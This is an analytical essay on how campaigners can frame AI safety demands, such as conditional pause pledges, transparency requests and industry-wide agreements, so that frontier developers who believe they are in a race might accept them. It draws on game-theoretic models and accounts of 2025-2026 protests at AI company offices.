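# Designing safety demands that AI developers locked in a race can accept

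## Why do developers who believe they are in a race refuse ordinary safety demands?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. As of 2026, the best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceX and several Chinese companies compete with them. Some of these companies' leaders warn strongly about their own products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the risks.

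Several outside groups press the developers to act on such warnings. PauseAI wants to pause the development of more capable models, and hundreds of people marched through London with its British branch in November 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* ("The risk of human extinction"). Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders founded Irreplaceable, an American group with the slogan "Freeze AI Now". It organised rallies across 50 US cities and campuses on October 20, 2026. About two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, where an organiser from Stop the AI Race also spoke, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Other organisations rely less on crowds, such as the Midas Project, an AI company watchdog founded by Tyler Johnston.

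Developers answer these groups mainly with the race belief, which holds that whoever builds the most powerful AI first gains a decisive advantage, so slowing down alone is self-defeating. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He applied the same reasoning to countries, arguing that if every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian states would keep going. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument about a pause, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by more than a thousand employees of AI companies, also describes "intense competitive pressure" against slowing unilaterally.

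Believing they are in a race gives developers a moral reason to refuse as well as a commercial one. An executive who thinks a less careful rival would probably win if the company dropped out will conclude that pausing unilaterally makes the world more dangerous. Shame has little effect on executives who think refusing is the responsible choice.

### How a corporate campaign works

Campaigners in other industries have learned to influence companies that do not share their views. Joseph Luders, as summarised by Turner and De Fazio, proposed that a movement's target tends to give in when the disruption the movement causes looks more costly than conceding. King (2011) adds that disruption should matter especially against corporations, because a few senior managers make the decisions and outsiders have few other ways to influence them.

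The American campaigns against battery cages, the small wire cages that house laying hens, followed this logic closely. *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* describes the method in a review by Open Philanthropy, which supplied most of the money. The advocacy groups agreed on a single request, to stop buying eggs from caged hens. They tried to meet each company first and show it the campaign they had planned, and many companies gave in then. Those that refused faced street protests, online videos, advertisements around their headquarters and shareholder resolutions. The groups also targeted one sector at a time, so that each pledge put pressure on the next company. After McDonald's pledged in September 2015, Taco Bell and Wendy's followed within months. Campaigns that began in early 2015 won pledges from more than 200 US companies, including all of the 25 largest grocers.

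Two features of the egg business made this possible. A food company that gives up caged eggs pays more for one ingredient, and it can estimate the increase in advance. Competition also helped the campaigners, since no grocer wanted to be the last one selling caged eggs. A developer that believes it is in a race can't put a limit on what it might lose by agreeing to a safety demand, and competition pushes it to refuse.

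### Why the sum comes out differently

In an example with invented numbers, two equally strong developers compete for a prize worth 100 to whichever gets there first. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so each one's position is worth 50. Campaigners ask one of them to pause. If it pauses while its rival carries on, its chance drops to 20% and its position is worth 20, a loss of 30. If it refuses, it loses only 5 from protests, hostile articles and some lost customers, which leaves it with 45. The developer therefore refuses, and the campaigners would have to hurt it more than six times as badly to change its answer.

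Developers who believe they are in a race refuse ordinary safety demands mainly because the prize is so large. If the developer thinks the prize is worth 1,000, it loses 300 by pausing alone, while the protest outside its office harms it no more than before. Developers do think the prize is enormous. In his January essay, Amodei imagines AI-related companies earning about $3 trillion a year, and calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation struggles to restrain it at all. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has boasted of a total market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public.

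One reasonable objection to this calculation is that bad publicity might reduce a developer's chance of winning, most obviously by putting off recruits, in which case the damage would grow with the value of the prize. In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Amodei says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of the company's own good influence, and Amodei names no practice that a rival adopted. Pressure of this kind could plausibly win small concessions, but to win a pause in the example it would have to reduce a developer's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and no AI campaign on record has come near that.

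The boycott of ChatGPT gives a rough idea of the real scale of such campaigns. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in March 2026, and a group called QuitGPT urged users to leave. *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) reports QuitGPT's claim that 4 million people joined. ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell from above 50% at the start of the year to 46.4% by the end of May. It is unclear how much the boycott contributed, because ChatGPT had also begun to show advertisements and rivals were growing fast. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's monthly users had grown by 62% in a year. In June, while public feeling about AI was getting worse, TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported a total of which QuitGPT's 4 million would be 0.4%.

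### Three ways to lower the price of agreeing

If campaigners cannot raise the cost of refusal above 30, they can try to bring the cost of agreement below 5.

One way is to make the promise conditional. A conditional commitment takes effect only if named rivals make or keep the same promise. In the example, the developer announces that it will pause if its rival does. If the rival declines, the promise never takes effect and the developer still has its 50% chance. The chance is also 50% if the rival accepts, because both pause and neither gains on the other. Signing therefore puts the developer at almost no disadvantage and spares it bad publicity. The danger is that the rival promises to pause but secretly carries on, which puts the honest developer back at 20%.

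Another way is to ask for something that barely reduces the developer's chance of winning. A transparency demand is a request that a developer publish something, such as test results or safety rules, without changing what it builds. Suppose that the staff time this takes, and the hints it gives competitors, lower the developer's chance from 50% to 49%. The developer then loses 1 by complying and still loses 5 from bad publicity by refusing, so the ordinary campaign works again, even if no rival cooperates.

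The remaining design is an industry-wide pledge, which binds all rivals equally. Several developers sign the same voluntary promises at once, so nobody has to move first and the signatories' odds of winning against one another do not change. A developer that has not signed can use the time to catch up, and a pledge among American companies will do little to reassure anyone who worries mainly about China.

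Amodei's September plan divides its steps along much the same lines. Anthropic acted alone and at once in admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access like an employee's. Limits on the rate of progress wait for coordination, first among companies and then among governments. According to the essay, coordinated pacing, which slows the growth of capabilities without halting it, would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) similarly reports experts saying that developers in general want rules that bind every company at the same time.

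Some laboratory evidence also suggests that a rival's conduct matters more than the threat of a penalty. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put 338 participants through a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected it to make players more careful. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and more often when they were behind than ahead. These last two findings come from unplanned analyses, and the players were not running companies, so the findings are suggestive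 at most. But they fit the idea that a promise conditional on a rival's conduct addresses what people in a race respond to.

### Sincere, convenient or both

All three designs assume that developers sincerely believe they are in a race, but the claim might be an excuse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction and largely remains one, that many of its loudest promoters profit from it, and that the real race is among companies based mostly in the United States. It also quotes reporters who found that Biden administration officials talked about beating China more bluntly in private than in public, which suggests that the government, at least, was sincere. The belief could also be sincere but wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) contends that racing is not in a racer's own interest, partly because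 it makes opponents more likely to race too.

Developers can fear AI and still keep building it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%, and in the same post defended the company as trying its best. Someone who holds both views needs a reason to keep building. Believing they are in a race is one possible reason, and their salary is another.

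A developer's conduct is better evidence of its motives than its statements are. A developer that refuses to slow down only because rivals would overtake it should welcome rules that bind those rivals, and should lobby for them. By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But in September Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company can have honest objections to a particular bill, but if it backs regulation in essays and fights it in legislatures, the race looks more like a convenient excuse. Support for rules is weaker evidence when it comes from the leader, because a rule that slows everybody also preserves the lead. Karpf observes that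 Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for pacing. A developer would provide better evidence by backing binding limits while it is behind, or by voluntarily giving up part of a lead. Internal documents that match its public argument would also help.

The three designs can be used to test whether the race is a developer's real reason for refusing. Each removes the objection that agreeing means losing the race. A developer that sincerely believes it is in a race should therefore agree or name a specific defect, such as having no way to check on its rivals. If it refuses even a request that requires almost nothing of it, the race cannot be the reason.

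### What a good demand has to achieve

A demand that developers accept may still accomplish nothing, especially if its burden was reduced to win their acceptance. Three questions distinguish useful demands from the rest.

A demand's added effect is the difference between what a developer did after the demand and what it would have done anyway. This is hard to measure even for cage-free egg pledges. In its review, Open Philanthropy was confident that companies would not have made the pledges without advocates, but conceded that much or all of the success may have been inevitable once the earliest companies had signed. Even after hundreds of companies had made cage-free commitments, *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* (Mendez and Peacock, 2023) reported that the effect of these commitments on the problem they target was not well known. The added effect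 is harder to measure for AI, because developers that already worry about safety may promise only what they had planned to do.

A safety demand can change what a developer does without lowering severe risk. Severe risk here means harm on the scale of a biological attack that kills millions, or of AI systems that people can no longer control. For example, a developer might publish a long document that it would otherwise have kept to itself, but still train and release exactly the same models on the same dates. Publishing the document lowers severe risk only if some reader can use it to make the developer change course.

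Outsiders can learn when a food company breaks a cage-free promise, because an auditor can check by looking in a barn. Cage-free campaigners publish a yearly review of which companies have kept their promises. In the latest edition, The Humane League (2026) found that most of the food manufacturers it examined had followed through, but some had removed their policies and others had stopped reporting.

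## When does a promise that depends on rivals change what a developer does?

A developer gives up little by signing a conditional commitment, but whether it keeps the commitment once its rival has also signed depends largely on how much it thinks it would lose in a disaster. Adding disasters to the example of two equally strong developers competing for a prize worth 100 shows why.

### One race, two prices for disaster

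Suppose the chance of a disaster is 20% if both developers race, 15% if only one races and 5% if both pause. A disaster destroys the prize, and each developer also loses 100, whichever of them caused it. When both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning. A developer that races alone wins 80% of the time.

If both sides race, each has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, in which case the prize is worth 50 to it on average, and a 20% chance of losing 100. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. The other values follow in the same way. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a disaster in which each side loses 300.

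| What happens | Worth to the developer if disaster costs 100 | Worth to the developer if disaster costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 20 | −20 |
| Both pause | 42.5 | 32.5 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 53 | 23 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 2 | −28 |

When the loss from a disaster is 100, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 53 instead of 42.5 if the rival pauses and 20 instead of 2 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 20 each, although they would get 42.5 each if both paused.

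Conditional promises do not solve this problem by themselves. Suppose both developers sign and the rival stops. The developer can then gain 10.5 by racing in secret, and it knows its rival has the same temptation. The promise therefore has to be enforced with a penalty greater than 10.5. Bad publicity took only 5 from the developer in the original example, so campaigners could not supply the whole penalty.

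When the loss from disaster is 300, the same race becomes an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to pause if it is confident that the other will too. If the rival pauses, pausing yields 32.5 and racing yields 23. If the rival races, racing is still better, yielding −20 compared with −28 for pausing. A joint race and a joint pause can therefore both last, and the developers need only enough confidence in each other to reach the joint pause, which is better for both. In this example, a developer should pause if it thinks the chance of its rival pausing is above about 46%. A sincere promise can provide that much confidence even if there is no penalty for breaking it.

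But the promise has to be sincere. A developer that secretly intends to race would make the same promise, because it gets 23 instead of −20 if its rival pauses. The rival therefore needs some other reason to believe the promise, such as evidence that the developer does regard disaster as that bad.

With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the loss from disaster exceeds 205, about twice the prize. Above 460, pausing is better even if the rival keeps racing, so a developer who puts the loss that high could commit to pausing unilaterally. Protesters have asked chief executives to pledge to pause if every rival pauses, and that pledge suits developers who put the loss between 205 and 460. Below 205, the pledge may still work with a modest penalty for cheating. If the loss is 160, for example, a developer gains only 4.5 by cheating, so a loss of 5 from bad publicity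 would be enough to deter it.

These are the developer's estimates of its own losses, and rivals may estimate theirs differently. If one developer puts its loss from a disaster at 300 and the other at 100, the second will race regardless of what it has promised. The first knows this, so it will race too.

### Contracts that bind nobody until enough have signed

An assurance contract binds nobody until enough parties have signed it. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the idea with the example of a town that needs a dike six feet high to survive a flood. A resident who helps build the dike gains 900 if the others help too. A resident who stays at home while the others build it gains 950, and one who works alone loses 100 in wasted effort.

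The mayor first announces that work will begin only if enough volunteers turn up. This prevents anyone from wasting effort on half a dike, but staying at home still leaves a resident 50 better off if the others do the work. The mayor then changes the rule so that work will begin only if every resident agrees to help. A resident who refuses now gets no dike, so the choice is between 900 and nothing.

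Under the same rule, a developer doesn't have to pause alone if its rival refuses to sign. But the rule doesn't protect it from a rival that signs and then cheats. Cheating is harder to detect here than among the neighbours, who can see whether a man is digging, because a developer can train a model in private. An assurance contract therefore still needs enforcement in the prisoner's dilemma, though it may be all the developers need in the assurance game.

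One weakness of requiring every signature is that a single refusal floods the town, even if the person refused by mistake. Residents who expect somebody to refuse have no reason to go to the town hall and sign, so their pessimism can itself cause the contract to fail. Tabarrok's remedy is to pay a bonus to everyone who signed if the contract fails, which makes signing worthwhile even for pessimists. Public credit for developers that sign early might have the same effect, at least partly.

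The threshold should make each signer pivotal, meaning that the contract fails without that signer. A pivotal signer can't enjoy the benefit while leaving the work to others. Tabarrok shows that an organiser who knows what the dike is worth to each resident should require every resident to sign if the goal is to make the largest profit from building it. An organiser who is unsure what it is worth to them should set the threshold slightly above the number of people likely to sign.

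This suggests that a pause agreement between AI developers should require the signature of every company whose racing would make the others give up the pause, and no other signatures. If a weak company's signature is required, that company can veto a deal it hardly affects. Leaving out a strong company is worse, because it could race alone for a payoff of 53 while the signatories get the lone pauser's payoff of 2.

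Most international environmental treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries ratify them. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, by Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, uses a model to show why countries that would rather leave the work to others still agree to such a threshold, even when the resulting coalition leaves some countries out. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports that in laboratory experiments, thresholds worked very well when the best outcome required all the players. When it required only some of them, players often deliberately blocked profitable coalitions, possibly because they thought it unfair that outsiders would benefit without contributing. Developers asked to pause while smaller competitors carry on might react similarly, even if those competitors pose no real threat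 to them.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies an assurance contract to AI developers. Under a windfall clause, a developer promises to give a large share of any extraordinary profits from AI to good causes. Here the promise takes effect only if all competitors have signed, so joining makes sense as long as everyone joining is better than no one joining. Giving away the windfall also narrows the gap between winning and losing, which leaves developers with less reason to neglect safety.

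A similar change would help in the prisoner's dilemma above. If the developers agreed to split 42 of the prize's 100 equally, whoever won, racing alone would be worth slightly less than a joint pause, and the dilemma would become an assurance game. Bova and colleagues find that developers in their model join more readily when competition is more dangerous, which fits the pattern in the table. They also acknowledge that enforcement could fail, because a company that wins the race might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

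### Joining, refusing and cheating

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who may refuse a pledge, or sign it and cheat. Two developers race over about 100 rounds for a large prize, choosing in each round whether to work safely or unsafely. Safe work costs more and moves a developer forward one step. Unsafe work moves it one and a half steps in the main simulations, but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

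A race falls into one of three kinds, depending on the chance of disaster for a developer that always works unsafely. Below about 33%, unsafe work is best for each developer and for the two together. Above about 78%, developers choose safety without any pledge. Between these values is a dilemma zone, where the pair would be better off working safely but unsafe work spreads anyway.

Before the race, each developer can sign a pledge to work safely throughout, which takes effect only if both sign. Some developers sign and keep their word. Others also punish a partner that cheats. Both kinds work unsafely if the other side won't sign. A third group signs and cheats, a fourth refuses to sign and works unsafely, and a fifth refuses but works safely anyway. Punishment slows both the cheat and the punisher, but usually slows the punisher less. In the simulation, a population of 100 developers starts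 with these five strategies, and developers copy whichever strategies earn more.

In the lower part of the dilemma zone, signatories that punish cheats came to dominate. Pledges reduced unsafe work there compared with punishment alone, most clearly when punishing a cheat also hurt the punisher. Pledges helped because signatories work unsafely against anyone who refuses to sign, so refusing brings no advantage over them. When punishing hurt the punisher, though, some cheats survived. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

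Real developers have few ways to slow a rival directly. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, suggest reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, and refusing to share knowledge with unsafe companies. Neither seems likely to slow a leading AI company much. The pledge model also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. In the model, unsafe work therefore counts as desirable when the risk is low. That conclusion wouldn't hold if the disaster killed bystanders.

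### When the rival is the enforcer

The two developers in the table choose once, but real developers can watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when this would be enough to lead two profit-seeking developers to hold back without a contract or government involvement.

At every moment, each developer chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed below one. There is no danger while the more advanced developer is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or grows as the distance increases. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. Even during a pause, models already above the threshold remain risky until safety catches up.

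A developer's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The first effect is larger, so both earn more if they advance together.

The pacing rule tells each developer what to do from any position:

- Developers that are level race up to the safety threshold and then advance only as fast as it rises. If they are already moderately above it, both pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would take too long to be worthwhile.
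- A developer that is behind races until it draws level.
- A leader chooses its best reply to a follower that is racing. It may hold back at once, race for a while and then hold back, or never hold back at all.

A leader that holds back gives up its lead because the follower will start pacing once the two are level, and the leader values that safer future more than staying ahead.

Whether pacing can last depends on how dangerous racing is compared with how profitable it is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing from the threshold just as unattractive as the changing risk does. They compare it with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the speed of the safety threshold, α is the rate at which a developer's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress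 lowers them. In one of their examples, *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

When the hazard is below 0.5, both developers earn more from racing together than from pacing together, so a promise to hold back offers them nothing. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, because each developer is willing to pace with a rival that follows the pacing rule but prefers to race against one that never slows down. The example sets the hazard at 0.9 and gives one developer a small lead. If that developer slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never slows, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make racing the better choice against such a rival. Above 1, joint racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a time even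 if its rival never does.

In this model, faster safety progress reduces risk directly and also makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2, so developers can sustain restraint at much lower levels of danger.

Developers can also use an explicit threat, under which both pace until one stops and then both race forever. With moderate risks, the threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when each developer prefers pacing together to racing together. It could provide the enforcement missing from the prisoner's dilemma, as long as the rival notices the cheating in time to respond.

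The model also puts a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date. This ceiling holds in every equilibrium, meaning every pattern of behaviour that neither developer would ever gain by abandoning. A developer can always pause by itself. Its rival then controls how far the frontier moves, and has its own reason to be careful, because a disaster would end its profits too. Pausing therefore guarantees the developer a minimum income. Since this guarantee will also exist later in the race, each developer can secure a little more at earlier stages, and repeating the argument raises the guaranteed minimum towards a limit. If a pattern were too dangerous, a developer would earn less than that minimum by following it, and so would abandon it.

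The proof assumes that the developers start level with each other at the safety threshold, that safety progresses at more than half of full racing speed, and that developers discount future profits at a higher rate than their own progress raises them. The ceiling depends on all these quantities, so it doesn't show that the remaining risk would be low. It is hard to know whether real safety research moves at close to half the speed of AI capabilities.

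The wording of a conditional promise can also leave both developers waiting for the other to act. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model of permanent stopping, finds that when news of a stop arrives late, each developer would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Two companies that each promised to stop once the other had done so could therefore wait indefinitely. A promise that took effect on a fixed date after both had signed would avoid this. The outcome in the model also depends on trust, because each developer suspects that its rival might be the kind that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the developers may stop immediately or race until disaster strikes.

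### How people behave in a race without promises

Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment could not make promises, so their behaviour shows what a promise would have to overcome. Between June 2024 and July 2025, the researchers recruited 471 people online in stages, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Each player played a company in a technological race. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, giving an average length of nine rounds.

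If two players both chose safe development in a round, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The player who had advanced furthest at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe.

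From the second round on, players chose unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The rules of the game help explain why raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made so little difference. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 60%, that move carries less than a 7% chance of a setback and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 103. With a maximum risk of 90%, it still raises them to about 99.

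In one analysis, the odds of a player choosing the unsafe option were more than twice as high if the opponent had done so in the round before. In a second analysis by the same researchers, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. In the most detailed analysis, being ahead made a significant difference only once the researchers had allowed for players' first moves. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices, though the researchers had expected it to. They list commitment mechanisms among the things to test next. An experiment that let some pairs sign a conditional pledge before the race would address the question directly.

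### Where real developers differ from the models

Most of these models have two players, but the frontier has more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months if they race, and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power they devote to research. Adding developers makes each one race harder, and if only one adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. These figures come from an illustrative scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the exact number of months matters less than the comparison between one developer's restraint and a rule for all.

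The more rivals a developer has, the harder it also is to be confident that all of them will pause. If a developer still needed to be 46% sure of this and had five rivals deciding independently, it would have to be about 86% sure of each one. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh argue that their case for stopping extends beyond two developers. Each one that stops knows that the rest will see it and respond, until the last developer left prefers to stop too. But this argument assumes that every developer sees every stop immediately and trusts all the others to reason correctly.

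Developers also start from unequal positions, which can break an assurance game. Suppose that a disaster has a payoff of -300 and that a joint pause leaves one developer behind, with a 30% chance of winning instead of 50%. The pause is worth only 13.5 to that developer. If it could win 80% of the time by racing while its rival paused, racing would be worth 23, and it would break the promise. Letting the laggard catch up first, as the pacing rule does, would remove its incentive to race but leave the leader worse off. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a leading and a lagging country, finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither side can be sure that racing would succeed.

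A company's progress is partly hidden until it releases a model, and a company that breaks its promise can use that time to build a lead. Whether companies hold back may therefore depend on how quickly rivals can detect cheating.

Extreme fear of disaster can also weaken a conditional promise. Suppose one developer puts its loss from a disaster at 500 and its rival puts its own at 100. The fearful developer prefers to pause even when the other races, so its threat to resume racing is not credible, and the rival can race alone and collect the lone racer's payoff of 53. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes the same problem between governments. In a scenario where a race at the start of a pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach, so no amount of monitoring can deter one. After about six months of safety research, racing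 becomes survivable enough for the threat to be credible.

Threats of retaliation are harder to make effective in a race that is run only once. In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. Han and colleagues found that adding this strategy to their 2020 model did not improve safety when one large prize ended the race. The developers in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* keep earning profits indefinitely, so a developer that cheats always has something to lose when its rival retaliates. But a developer that holds the race belief expects to have little to fear from its rivals once it has won, so they would have to catch it cheating and respond before the race ended.

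## What happened when protesters asked chief executives to pause if every rival paused?

Two protesters held hunger strikes outside AI companies' offices in September 2025. At Anthropic's office in San Francisco, Guido Reichstadter delivered a letter urging Amodei to halt frontier development immediately. At Google DeepMind's office in London, Michaël Trazzi called for a conditional pause, which was easier to accept. He wanted the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to state publicly that it would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to stop too. On Trazzi's fourth day without food, Particle News reported that neither company had immediately replied to requests for comment.

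Four months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and every country joined in. He replied, "I think so," but said it would take international collaboration, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

In a separate session with Amodei, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei, who expected powerful AI sooner, said he preferred Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years. When the moderator pointed out that he could slow down, Amodei answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he added that if the United States stopped selling them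 chips, the competition would be between himself and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

Stop the AI Race (2026), the group for which Trazzi now spoke, told supporters on an event page that Amodei had offered at Davos to meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. Amodei's remarks in the joint session were narrower. He spoke of working out the competition with Hassabis if China were denied chips, and did not mention a pause.

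### The marches and the companies' answers

On February 28, 2026, protesters marched from OpenAI's London office to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300 and called it the largest protest yet to focus on AI. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, described a group of 100 at the rally beforehand. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against harm from existing AI products. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* quoted a speaker who listed the marchers' concerns as safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity, so the turnout is a poor guide to how many people wanted a conditional pause. The formal demand, published on the event page *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, was that the chief executive of every AI company declare support for "a pause in principle".

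Three weeks later, on March 21, Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On its final event page, the group asked every chief executive to "publicly commit to pausing frontier AI development if every other lab does the same" (Stop the AI Race, 2026). The page lists 189 people as having attended. A local television station's story, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026), reported "dozens" outside Anthropic.

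A larger coalition of 13 groups marched on July 11 from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported that hundreds of people marched, and the writer Robin Sloan estimated the crowd in the low hundreds. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) admired the demand because it was specific and companies could conceivably meet it, and would not have joined a general protest against AI.

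Anthropic came closest to agreeing. In a post published between the two San Francisco marches, its research institute wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that it would help build systems to check that everyone had stopped. If such systems existed, the institute wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

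OpenAI took a different position that week, saying in a report that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Within days of the July march, Hassabis proposed that an American standards body receive new models 30 days before launch, and that the leading developers could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor. Musk made no comparable offer before September, when he and the other three chief executives backed some form of slower progress.

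### Saying yes and signing

Stop the AI Race did not count Anthropic's statement as a success. Its organisers argued that a company that expects to pause hasn't committed to pausing. "We expect that we would" is a forecast, so Anthropic could decide not to pause without breaking a promise. Hassabis's "I think so" was weaker still, because he was asked whether he would advocate a pause, and he answered for himself without committing Google DeepMind or its parent company.

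A conditional commitment has to give rivals something to rely on. If four developers promise to pause once all four have signed, each can count signatures and know when its own obligation begins. But if one of them has only told an interviewer that a pause sounds sensible, the others cannot tell whether the condition has been met, so stopping would be risky.

The campaigners did not always keep to this distinction. In London, PauseAI demanded only that executives say they would support a pause. Hassabis had arguably done that already, and PauseAI's press release presented his answer as an example for other executives to follow. Stop the AI Race wrote that he had "taken the first step", which better fits that group's own standard.

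### What would a chief executive be promising?

The wording changed from one march to the next, and Anthropic added a version of its own.

| Version | Who else must pause | How anyone would know | What would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI UK, February 2026 | "every other player" | Independent auditors would monitor companies and countries under a treaty | Not defined |
| Stop the AI Race, March 2026 | "every other lab" | Not stated | "frontier AI development" |
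| Anthropic, June 2026 | "other developers at or near the frontier" | Systems for checking, which do not yet exist | Frontier development, which might only slow |
| Stop the AI Race, July 2026 | "every other major lab in the world" | Rivals must pause "credibly" | "frontier model development" |

Read literally, the March version gives a veto to any start-up that calls itself an AI lab. The July version adds the word "major", which removes most of these vetoes, but someone still has to decide which companies are major. Anthropic's test depends on how capable a company's models are, so it would cover a newcomer that caught up and drop a company that fell behind. It also lets developers argue about where the frontier is. Under all three versions, some of the companies that would have to pause are Chinese, and SFist (2026) commented before the March event that getting them all to agree "seems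 impossible".

The word "credibly" protects a developer from a rival that announces a pause but carries on in secret. Without it, a press release from each competitor would be enough to trigger the promise. The developer therefore needs evidence, but the July wording doesn't specify what evidence would be enough or who would judge it. A developer that judged for itself could always find the evidence insufficient. An early version of Stop the AI Race's March page addressed this by requiring independent auditors, but the demand on the final page left them out.

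The words "does the same" could mean either pausing or promising to pause. If they mean pausing, they create the deadlock described in *Racing to Ruin*, where each developer waits for the others to stop first. Trazzi's 2025 request avoided this because it took effect once the other companies had agreed. He seems to have had the same order in mind in March, when he told Campbell that "once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause", enforcing it would be possible.

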